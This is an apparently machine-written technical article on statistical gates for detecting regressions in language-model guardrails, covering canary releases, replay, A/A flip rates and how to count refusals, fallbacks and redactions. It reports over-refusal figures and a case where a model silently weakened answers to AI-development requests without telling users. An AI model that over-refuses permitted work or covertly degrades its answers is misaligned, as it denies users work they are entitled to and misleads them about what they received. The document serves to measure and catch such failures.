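# Statistical release gates for detecting regressions in language model guardrails

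## What a guardrail release gate decides

A guardrail is any component of a language model system that refuses a request, blocks an output or edits a text under a policy. Operators of chat assistants and customer-service agents change their guardrails often, sometimes to stop a newly discovered attack and sometimes to allow harmless questions that the old version rejected. Before a release, the operator sets a rule, called a release gate, for which measurements let the new version go forward. Based on this rule, the operator promotes the new version to the next stage, holds it at the current stage while more data comes in, or rolls back to the old version.

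Software teams have long released new code to a small part of their traffic first, and guardrail operators have borrowed the practice. It is not quite as straightforward for guardrails, because a failing web server returns an error code, but when a guardrail refuses a reasonable question or lets out an answer it should have stopped, the logs record this in the same way as a correct decision. A small change of wording can also flip a guardrail's decision, so an operator can learn little about the traffic as a whole from a handful of hand-picked examples.

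### What an update changes

Some refusals come from the model itself. Developers train it to decline certain requests, and it writes the refusal as ordinary text. Changing this behaviour means training the model again, and developers usually make other changes at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT's model often combines many small training changes, which the company tests separately and then merges. An operator who wanted only different refusals may get a model that behaves differently in other ways.

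Separate classifiers are models, usually smaller ones, that read the request, the response or both and return a verdict. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two such checks at Uber. One reads the user's message before the agent (a language model that can call tools) starts work, and the other reads the agent's answer before the user gets it. Each produces a single token, allow or block. After a block, the user typically gets a fixed message. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a less restrictive outcome, in which the request goes to a less capable model and the user gets a notice.

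Retraining a guardrail classifier leaves the main model unchanged but can change decisions that nobody meant to change. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) work on a guardrail system at Cisco. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, they worry that a new version could start blocking an input that the previous version allowed, disrupting a customer's work. They release hand-written pattern rules quickly because a rule's effect is fairly predictable, but spend days to weeks on a new detection model.

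Redaction tools mask parts of a text and let the rest through. In OpenAI's example for its Privacy Filter model, the filter replaces names, an email address, a phone number and a file number in a short work email with labels for the kind of data removed. It also masks a product's launch date, which many readers would not consider personal. Amazon's guardrail service lets customers choose between masking the detected items and blocking the whole text, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. The same detection can therefore lead to redaction in one product and refusal in another.

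The easiest updates change only a threshold or a written policy, not a model. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a simple threshold. The filter rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. At the low strength setting it blocks only texts rated high, at medium it also blocks those rated medium, and at high it also blocks those rated low. Raising the strength adds blocks and removes none, provided the ratings do not change.

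Edits to policy text have no such guarantee. Uber's classifier reads written lists of permitted and forbidden intents, so rewording one sentence can make it newly allow some requests and newly forbid others. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a small accident in which a prompt edit dropped a firm policy reminder. The measure of policy violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12 on the automatic tests, and the remedy was to revert the edit.

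### Regressions in two directions

A regression occurs when an update unintentionally makes a guardrail worse. The guardrail may refuse more requests that the policy permits (over-refusal) or miss more harm, including leaks of sensitive data that it should have masked. Pal and colleagues measure both with a false-blocked rate, the share of legitimate messages that the guardrail blocks, and a false-approved rate, the share of messages it should block but lets through.

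Sharpening the wording of a policy's permitted list cut the false-approved rate on one benchmark from 9.9% to 4.7% and left the false-blocked rate almost unchanged at 3.6%. Adding a list of forbidden intents cut false approvals further, to 2.0%, but raised false blocks to 8.2%. The second edit therefore catches 270 more of every 10,000 messages that should be blocked, but wrongly blocks 460 more of every 10,000 legitimate ones. On most live services, legitimate messages vastly outnumber those that should be blocked.

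An update can also be meant to increase refusals. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic announced a new classifier to close one reported way around its model's cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the company accepted that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update in the opposite direction. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. A gate that forbade every rise in refusals, or every fall, would have stopped one of these updates. The operator has to write down the intended change first, then set a margin for everything else, which is the largest worsening it will accept.

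A steady refusal rate is no proof that the decisions underneath have stayed the same. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language model systems safely, proposes a direct measure of change between versions:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_1(x) \neq g_2(x)\right]$$

Here $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ are the outcomes that the old and new versions give for a request $x$ (answer, abstain, escalate and so on), and the probability is taken over a set of requests. If version 1 refuses 200 requests out of 10,000 and version 2 refuses a different 200, the refusal rate is 2.0% both times and $D$ is 4%. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so *RADE* treats a nonzero $D$ as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. $D$ also does not count changes within one kind of outcome. If both versions mask something in a text, but only version 2 leaves the phone number readable, the request does not count toward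 $D$.

### The stages of a release

Testing starts with a fixed set of examples that people have already labeled, so the operator can immediately count both false positives and false negatives. Pal and colleagues use three pools: clear-cut cases, attacks together with hard boundary cases, and a sample of production traffic. They keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those that validate it, and a candidate must pass on all three pools. Because people chose the mix of examples, a 3% error rate on the set may not be close to the error rate on production traffic.

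Replay keeps the mix of inputs constant by running both versions on the same stored inputs, usually a random sample of past conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Replay does not provide labels showing which decisions are correct. Pal and colleagues point out that a disagreement between two policies is a reason to investigate but cannot serve as an error rate, because the old version may have been wrong. A stored conversation also stops being realistic at the first changed decision, because if version 2 had refused the second message, the user would have written a different third one.

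In a shadow deployment, the new guardrail runs on live traffic and the operator records its decisions without enforcing them. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails calls this setting detect mode (AWS, *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). One advantage is the volume of traffic, which makes it possible to measure low flag rates. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used shadow deployment to measure a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's newer system, against 0.38% for the earlier one. At the newer system's rate, a sample of 5,000 conversations would have contained only two or three flags, too few for a useful estimate.

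Running a new version under live conditions can expose regressions that sandbox tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on upgrades to embodied agents, AI systems that act through a physical body such as a robot. Tests in an isolated sandbox caught 60% of the regressions detected. The other 40% appeared only in shadow running and included faults that depended on live timing. That 40% may not carry over to guardrails, which are probably less sensitive to timing than robots are. Shadow running also cannot show how users react to the new version, because they never receive its decisions.

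A canary enforces the new version on a small, randomly chosen share of live traffic, often 1–5% according to arc42, a reference site on software architecture. Users in that share now see the new version's refusals, and the operator can watch whether they rephrase, complain or give up. They are also exposed to its mistakes, which is why the share is small. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic, which adds only one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

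That dilution hides the problem in the totals, so the operator compares the canary with a control arm, a comparable share of traffic that stays on the old guardrail over the same hours. Google warns against before-and-after comparisons because time is one of the largest sources of change in any metric, and weekend users may behave quite differently from weekday users.

Operators learn from a canary only about what they chose to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o sycophantic, or too eager to please and agree. The update concerned the model's general behaviour more than its guardrails, but it had gone through a similar sequence of offline evaluations, trials by expert testers, safety evaluations, and a comparison on a small number of users. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the experts felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release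 process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday.

Wider rollout raises the new version's share of traffic in steps until it serves everyone. As that share grows, rare faults become easier to count, but the control arm shrinks, making a fair comparison less likely. Swanda and colleagues keep the old and new versions deployed side by side and never overwrite either, so they can roll back by rerouting traffic. Rollback can be slower when the change is in the main model; OpenAI's took about 24 hours.

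### Testing for a difference

Consider an invented assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a day. Version 2 of its guardrail is to replace version 1, which currently produces these figures:

| Outcome | Share of conversations | Per day | Expected in a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2.0% | 4,000 | 200 |
| Something redacted | 8% | 16,000 | 800 |
| Leak | about 0.1% | about 200 | about 10 |

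Redactions and blocks are easy to count from the guardrail's own records. Finding leaks requires someone to read a sample of outputs, because a guardrail doesn't record a phone number it missed. The 2.0% also combines correct refusals with over-refusals.

Suppose the operator samples 10,000 conversations under version 1 and a separate 10,000 under version 2, and finds 200 refusals in the first sample and 236 in the second. The gap is 0.36 percentage points, which on the full traffic would be 720 more refusals a day. It might also be luck. A hypothesis test is a procedure for judging whether luck is a good enough explanation. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two versions refuse at the same underlying rate, and compares the observed gap with the gap that chance would typically produce. The yardstick is the standard error:

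$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.0200 \times 0.9800}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0236 \times 0.9764}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.207 \text{ percentage points}$$

The observed gap is 0.36 / 0.207, or about 1.74 standard errors.

Whether that sets off an alarm depends on two choices the operator must make before seeing the counts. One is the false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. At the usual 5%, about one harmless update in twenty fails the test by chance. The other is whether the test is one-sided, raising an alarm only for a large increase in refusals, or two-sided, raising an alarm for a large change in either direction. At 5%, a one-sided test needs a gap of 1.645 standard errors and a two-sided test needs 1.96. The gap of 36 refusals falls between these thresholds, so version 2 fails the one-sided test but passes the two-sided one. A one-sided test is natural for leaks,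 since a drop in leaks is not a problem, but the choice is less clear for refusals, because an unplanned drop could mean that version 2 has stopped catching something.

Power is the probability that the test detects a worsening of a stated size. If version 2's true refusal rate were 2.5%, or 1,000 more refusals a day, the one-sided test on these samples would raise an alarm about 77% of the time. If the rate were 2.2%, or 400 more refusals a day, the test would raise an alarm only about 25% of the time, so a pass would be weak evidence against an increase of that size.

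A confidence interval is often more useful than the verdict, because it gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from −0.04 to 0.76 percentage points, or from about 90 fewer refusals a day to about 1,500 more. If the operator's margin is 0.5 points, it is sensible to hold the release, because the data fit both no change and a worsening well beyond the margin.

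An operator can also reverse the null hypothesis and assume that version 2 is worse by at least the margin. The new version then passes only if the data contradict that assumption. If the same two refusal rates had come from 100,000 conversations on each version, the interval for the difference would have run from 0.23 to 0.49 percentage points. Version 2 would almost certainly refuse more often than version 1, but it would still pass because the whole interval would be below the margin.

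## Measuring how much decisions vary before any update

A guardrail built on a model can refuse a conversation and later answer an identical one, with no update in between. When an operator replays stored conversations through version 1 and version 2, some decisions will therefore change for reasons other than the update, and the operator needs to know roughly how many to expect. An input that gets different decisions in two runs is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of inputs that flip. $D$ above is the flip rate between two versions, and the same calculation works for two runs of one version.

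### A learned approximation of a policy

To train a guardrail classifier, developers collect texts, label them as permitted or forbidden, and adjust the model until its verdicts mostly match the labels. The classifier then scores each new text, and the guardrail blocks the text if its score is above a threshold. The boundary between allowed and blocked texts comes from the examples and only roughly follows the one the policy's writers intended. If the threshold is 0.50, a text that scores 0.95 will probably stay blocked when something small changes, but a text that scores 0.51 may not.

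More training can narrow the gap between classifier and policy, but for some policies it cannot close it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as the set of texts it forbids, and calls the policy decidable if some algorithm can take any text and always reach the correct verdict. The paper assumes that the language model could, in principle, produce any finite text. It then proves that a perfect guardrail, which blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if the policy is decidable. The idea of the proof is that a perfect guardrail would itself be the deciding algorithm. If the policy is undecidable, every guardrail gets infinitely many texts wrong.

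A ban on listed phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. Adding a harmful action to the end of any harmless program creates a new program that a perfect guardrail would block exactly when the original eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes.

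The theorem does not rule out a perfect guardrail for real models, which stop at a maximum length and so can produce only finitely many texts. In principle, that guardrail could be an extremely long list. The theorem also takes no account of how often texts occur, so the errors could all be on texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use, some guardrail blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks an arbitrarily small share of outputs. That guardrail is hard to find and to recognise. If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can read an arbitrary guardrail's code and determine whether it blocks everything it should. Amer and colleagues recommend writing a requirement as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

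An operator can estimate a guardrail's error rate under normal use from a sample. A sample is hardly needed for a rule that masks nine digits in a fixed layout, because a programmer can check the rule directly. But most guardrail policies depend on words such as "harmful" or "personal", which nobody has defined precisely enough to allow a proof, so sampling is the practical check.

### Why one input can get two decisions

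A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. When the temperature setting is above zero, the software picks at random, favouring high scores, and raising it gives low-scoring tokens a better chance. At temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt can still produce different outputs under greedy decoding, although *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that testers often treat it as reproducible.

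The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. The chips that run language models usually keep more digits, but the order still affects the last ones. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this order can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab call this varying load the primary reason that nearly all language model services give varying outputs.

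A difference in the last digit can change which token the software picks only when the top two scores are almost equal. The later text may then differ too. If a guardrail answers with the single token "allow" or "block", changing that token reverses the decision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration with one prompt and greedy decoding. In a batch of 8 copies of the prompt, the output first differed from that of a solo run at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, it matched the solo run exactly.

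Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes refusals. In tests on three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of these changes by hand and found that only 17 were real; in most of the others, the model had just reworded its refusal. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. A wider comparison of 15 models, scored automatically, gave rates from 0.00% to 2.39%, so an operator can't safely rely on a rate measured on another model.

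Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 inputs that had flipped before, 22 flipped again with standard software and none did with the batch-invariant version. The main objection is that batch-invariant software is slower. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output forced a whole batch of 11 through slower code and cut throughput by 56%. Serving frameworks have begun to adopt the method anyway, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). An operator might use it only for replay, but the replay would then run on different code from the live service and could miss flips that users will encounter.

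### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured refusals on a larger scale, using random sampling as well as greedy decoding. Four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. An average of 7.8% of requests got more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

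These figures would be lower with two runs instead of five. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two runs disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$, but five runs include at least one disagreement about 41% of the time. The three-way labels also raise the flip rate. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests flipped, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

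Inconsistent labelling caused some of the flips. For 154 requests, one Qwen model gave identical text in all five runs at temperature 0, but the labelling model still gave mixed labels to nine of them. Those nine are a ninth of the Qwen model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true share may be higher, because this check can detect inconsistent labelling only when the texts are identical.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single runs with repeated ones, using a different labelling model. A single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. When compared with the majority of five runs at the same temperature, a single run matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A single greedy run therefore predicts fairly well what the same model will usually do at temperature 0.

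The four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently. A bigger problem for an operator is that all 876 prompts ask for something harmful, while most ordinary conversations are nowhere near being refused. In the hypothetical assistant that refuses 2% of conversations, a flip rate of 7.8% would mean 780 flips in 10,000 conversations, almost four times the number of refusals. The real flip rate is probably far lower, but the operator has to measure it.

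Decisions also flip more often on some subjects than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. This is likely because developers give models clear training on self-harm, while the rules on quoting a song or a book are vaguer.

Reruns can also change summary figures when the test set is small. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Rerunning a test changed the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts by 1 to 6 percentage points. An operator who saw a 5-point change after an update, on a test set of that size, could not confidently attribute it to the update.

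### When the surrounding text changes

Live inputs are rarely identical, and the text around a request can change a decision too. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless passages added this way change a guardrail's verdict. The models used as guardrails were three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and two open-weight models from OpenAI. Each model classified 6,795 harmful queries twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages attached.

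The verdict flipped for 10.9% of queries on average, ranging from 3% for the most consistent guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. She and colleagues also tested the models as output guardrails, which classify a query together with its response, and found that 8.4% of verdicts flipped.

A flip can also correct a mistake, so a flip rate needs splitting. A harmful flip turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse. If $h$ is the share of inputs with a harmful flip and $b$ the share with a helpful one, then

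$$\text{flip rate} = h + b, \qquad \text{change in error rate} = h - b.$$

In the tests on harmful queries, 72% of the input flips were harmful on average, and the share of harmful queries that the guardrails missed rose by about 7 percentage points. The responses had no labels, so She and colleagues read a sample of 150 output flips and judged 64% of them harmful.

On 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of input verdicts flipped, but only 33% of those flips were harmful. Most of the rest released a query that the guardrail had wrongly blocked. Such blocks were common because the queries came from two collections designed to provoke over-refusal. She and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia text makes a guardrail more likely to return the verdict "safe", which would explain both results. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guardrails,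 but raised the proportion of flips that were harmful for four of the five.

A change to the document collection can alter a guardrail's decisions even when the guardrail itself hasn't changed. An operator who replays stored conversations should therefore store the retrieved passages with them.

Rewording a request can have a similar effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports tests of six guardrail models on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Fewer than 1% of verdicts flipped when a model had been confident that the original was safe, but between 36% and 75% flipped, depending on the model, when it had been confident that the original was unsafe. Most live traffic is in the confidently safe group, so the overall flip rate could be tiny even if the guardrail's blocks are easy to undo.

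The operator's wording also affects refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) on 36 biology prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies.

### Redaction and changes of format

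Redaction rules that match fixed patterns always give the same result on the same text, so their flip rate on identical inputs is zero. They can still fail when people write the same information differently. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) wrote templates for 100 tidy English texts and 560 messy ones and filled them with invented personal details. The messy texts had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation, chatty phrasing or a mixture of languages. The researchers measured recall, the share of sensitive items that a tool finds.

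| Item | Tool | Recall on tidy text | Recall on messy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | spaCy and Presidio | 0.725 | 0.457 |
| Location | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.938 | 0.471 |
| Credit card number | Presidio | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Credit card number | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.000 | 0.543 |
| Social security number | Presidio | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Social security number | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.000 | 0.922 |

SpaCy finds names and places with a trained model. Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool, combines fixed patterns with spaCy by default, which is presumably why their location figures are the same. On messy text, both missed 54 of every 100 locations, up from about 28. Presidio's patterns still worked well on rigid formats such as social security numbers, but missed email addresses spelled out with "at" and "dot".

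Some of these misses would not be leaks. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, often treated a city as part of a longer street address and labelled many credit card numbers as social security numbers, but a product that masks all of those types would still have hidden the text. On the other hand, Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found if the tool marked any part of it, so a half-masked address counted as a success. A count of documents in which something sensitive stays readable is closer to what an operator needs, and the next section covers it.

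### Running version 1 against itself

An A/A test compares a version with itself. The operator runs version 1 twice on the same random sample of stored inputs, with the same settings, and counts the decisions that flip. Both runs should go through the same software as live traffic, because the route a request takes can affect the decision more than the model does. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate a pseudoscientific claim in all 15 runs through its website, but rated it without refusing through the API.

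Here is an invented A/A test on 10,000 conversations with the assistant:

| Category | Conversations | Refused in run 1 | Refused, then answered | Answered, then refused | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 600 | 60 | 9 | 11 | 3.3% |
| Copyright | 400 | 40 | 10 | 9 | 4.8% |
| Medical | 1,500 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 7,500 | 70 | 3 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 26 | 29 | 0.55% |

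On a rerun, 26 of the 200 refusals (13%) did not recur, although the refusal rate rose just from 2.00% to 2.03% and 0.55% of all decisions flipped. Over a third of the flips were in copyright, which makes up 4% of the traffic. If an update later changes 20 copyright decisions, that is about as many as a rerun would change, but 20 changes in "everything else" would deserve a closer look.

An update can look more disruptive than it is without a measure of how much decisions vary between runs of the same version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares two versions of a judge, a model that scores other models' outputs, used to select the top 30% of a set of items. Switching versions changed 27.3% of the selection, while rerunning the newer version changed 18.2%, two thirds as much.

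The two middle columns of flips help separate random flips from systematic shifts. Suppose version 1 refuses a conversation with probability $p$ each time. The chance that it refuses first and then answers is $p(1-p)$, the same as the chance that it answers first and then refuses. Random flips should therefore split about evenly between the two directions, whatever the value of $p$. They add noise to a comparison but don't change the refusal rate on average. A systematic shift produces more flips in one direction and changes the rate. A paired significance test can show how uneven the split has to be before chance is a poor explanation.

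*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) contains what is in effect an unintended A/A test, on agent tasks rather than refusals. When 100 tasks were rerun at temperature 0, six successes became failures and nine failures became successes, a split that chance could easily produce. Kadadekar's comparison of 15 models under different batch conditions looks more like a shift towards refusal, with 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. However, those 240 flips are not all independent, because the same prompts recur across conditions. In a separate test that varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 flips went towards the less safe answer, so the direction may depend on the setup.

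An easy mistake is to rerun only the conversations that version 1 refused, perhaps to save money. In the invented test, 26 of those 200 would be answered the second time, and the rerun would miss any conversations that changed from answered to refused. Refusals would seem to have fallen by 13% even though the system had not changed.

Repeating the runs and averaging the results reduces the effect of random flips, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats as prediction noise. This does not reduce data noise, which comes from the particular inputs sampled, so the operator also needs more inputs.

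The operator should also repeat the A/A test during a busy hour and a quiet one, because batch sizes change with load. It also helps to run the same inputs again a week later. If decisions flip equally in both directions between back-to-back runs but mostly towards refusal between runs a week apart, something has probably changed in between, such as a hosted model that its provider has updated. Small samples are of little use for detecting such changes. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused one prompt in 6 of 20 runs and, at a later date, in 3 of 20, a difference that would often occur by chance.

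To measure how a guardrail reacts to new wording or formats, which rerunning identical inputs cannot show, the operator can run version 1 on a sample of stored inputs and on altered copies of them. The copies might be paraphrased, lack some punctuation or include an extra retrieved passage. People then need to label each decision that flips between an input and its altered copy as harmful or helpful. Running version 2 on the same two sets would show whether the update has made the guardrail more fragile, even if its refusal rate has stayed the same.

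## Defining refusals and redactions so that they can be counted

An operator can count flips without deciding which of two decisions was right. Counting errors takes more work because someone has to check each decision against the policy.

### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Suppose reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations with the invented assistant under both versions of its guardrail and check every decision against the policy:

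| Policy verdict | Version 1 refused | Version 1 answered | Version 2 refused | Version 2 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 50 | 9,770 | 80 | 9,740 |
| Forbidden | 150 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 200 | 9,800 |

Both versions refuse 2.0% of conversations, but version 2 makes more of both kinds of error. Over-refusals rise from 50 to 80 and missed harms from 30 to 60. On the full traffic of 200,000 conversations a day, that is 600 more of each.

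If $F$ is the number of forbidden conversations, $M$ the number of missed harms and $O$ the number of over-refusals, the number of refusals is

$$R = F - M + O.$$

When both versions run on the same conversations, $F$ does not change, so the change in refusals is the change in $O$ minus the change in $M$. The refusal rate therefore stays the same whenever both kinds of error increase by the same number.

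The error rate also depends on the denominator. Version 1's 50 over-refusals are 25% of its refusals but only 0.5% of the permitted conversations, and its 30 missed harms are 17% of the forbidden conversations but 0.3% of all conversations. All four figures are correct, but the system's defenders and critics would probably quote different ones. Errors per 10,000 conversations are the most convenient measure for a gate, because the operator knows the number of conversations without labelling them all.

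The rate at which two versions disagree cannot replace the labels, and Pal and colleagues decline to treat it as an error rate. Suppose version 2 repeats all 80 of version 1's errors and adds 60 new ones. Version 2's error rate is then 1.4%, but the versions disagree on only 60 conversations, or 0.6%, because comparing them does not reveal the 80 errors they share.

Uber's team gets labels for production traffic from a stronger model acting as a judge. It receives the agent's permitted scope and the conversation, but not the guardrail's decision, which might otherwise sway it. People then review the cases where judge and guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, since both models can make the same mistake. (A judge has errors of its own, which a later section covers.)

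Even a perfect judge needs a policy that covers ambiguous cases. Pal and colleagues wrote 180 mixed messages, each joining a legitimate request to a forbidden or off-topic one, such as a hotel booking followed by an instruction to send data to a stranger. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Its false-blocked rate on the whole benchmark is 3.6% if the policy forbids mixed messages and 17.1% if the policy permits them, even though its decisions are the same in both cases. An operator who chooses the policy after seeing the results can therefore make the same update pass or fail.

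### What counts as a refusal

A refusal rate can be a share of requests, conversations or users. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, Anthropic's early data for Claude Fable 5 showed that its safety classifier triggered a switch to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The corresponding share of requests depends on how long sessions are. If each session had ten requests and each request independently had a 0.5% chance of being flagged, the classifier would flag at least one request in 4.9% of sessions.

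The conversation is usually the better unit for a gate. If a user rephrases a refused question three times and is refused each time, a count of requests records four refusals, while a count of conversations records one. Requests in the same conversation also tend to have the same outcome, so a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. However, longer conversations have more chances to include a refusal, so an update that makes people chat for longer can raise the rate of refused conversations even if requests are refused no more often. For this reason, it helps to record the number of requests too.

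Some safeguards act on whole accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes account-level checks that reroute requests and a plan to move to request-level checks in most cases. One account-level decision can affect hundreds of harmless requests. A count of requests would then mostly measure how busy the flagged accounts are.

Partial refusals are hard to count because one reply can be both too cautious and too permissive. Counting partial answers as refusals more than halved Larsen's flip rate, so this choice matters. One solution is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each reply: did it leave out something permitted that the user asked for, and did it include something forbidden? A good reply to the message about the hotel would make the booking and ignore the instruction about the data, so both answers would be "no". A classifier that can only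 allow or block the whole message cannot get "no" on both questions here.

Falling back to a weaker model is harder to notice. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety document disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to requests related to cutting-edge AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. Users still got an answer and were not told it had been weakened, so anyone counting refusals from the text of the replies would have found nothing unusual.

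Within days Anthropic made these interventions visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that flagged requests would now openly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would receive a reason. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be targeted more narrowly and have very few false positives. It said that hiding the safeguards had been the wrong choice. For measurement, the operator's own records matter more than the notice. An operator can log every intervention without announcing any, but outsiders cannot log interventions they cannot see. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them.

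The same classifier decision can also affect users differently. Claude users can turn off automatic model switching in their settings, and Anthropic says that a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead of going to another model. If many users turned switching off in the week of a release, blocks would rise and fallbacks would fall even if the guardrail hadn't changed. The operator should therefore log the classifier's decision separately from what the user received.

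Other outcomes are neither answers nor ordinary refusals. OpenAI tells some users that a request needs additional safety checks, and offers them a faster but possibly less capable model if they would rather not wait. Developers may get an error code instead of text. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes an OpenAI notice that API requests from an account with suspended access return the code `cyber_policy`. A program that searches replies for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss this error.

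Technical rejections can look like blocks. Uber's guardrail rejects prompts above a length limit before its classifier processes them, and these prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic, which is more than the invented assistant's entire refusal rate. If an operator logged such rejections as refusals, a change in the length limit could easily hide the effect of a policy change on the measured refusal rate.

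A workable scheme for the log might look like this:

| What happens | Where the operator finds it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines in its own words | Text of the reply | Refusal |
| The model answers only part of the request | Text of the reply | Refusal if a permitted part is missing |
| A classifier blocks the request or the reply | Guardrail log | Refusal |
| A weaker model answers | Log of which model replied | Fallback |
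| Extra checks hold up the answer | Timing log | Delay |
| The prompt is too long | Serving log | Technical rejection |

Fallbacks need their own limit, and so does the combined number of refusals and fallbacks. Otherwise, an update that turned every block into a fallback would appear to have eliminated refusals.

The sum of model refusals and classifier blocks also matters. Suppose the model declines 120 conversations and the classifier blocks 80. A stricter classifier then blocks 40 of the conversations that the model would have declined. Blocks rise from 80 to 120, but the total stays at 200. An operator who gated on blocks alone would stop the release, even though users would notice no difference. The separate counts still help find the cause when the total changes.

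The log should also record the category of each block. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, but only in the three categories where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026: biology, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and frontier model development. An overall over-refusal rate would hide the difference between these categories and those with higher false positive rates.

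### Leaks per entity and per document

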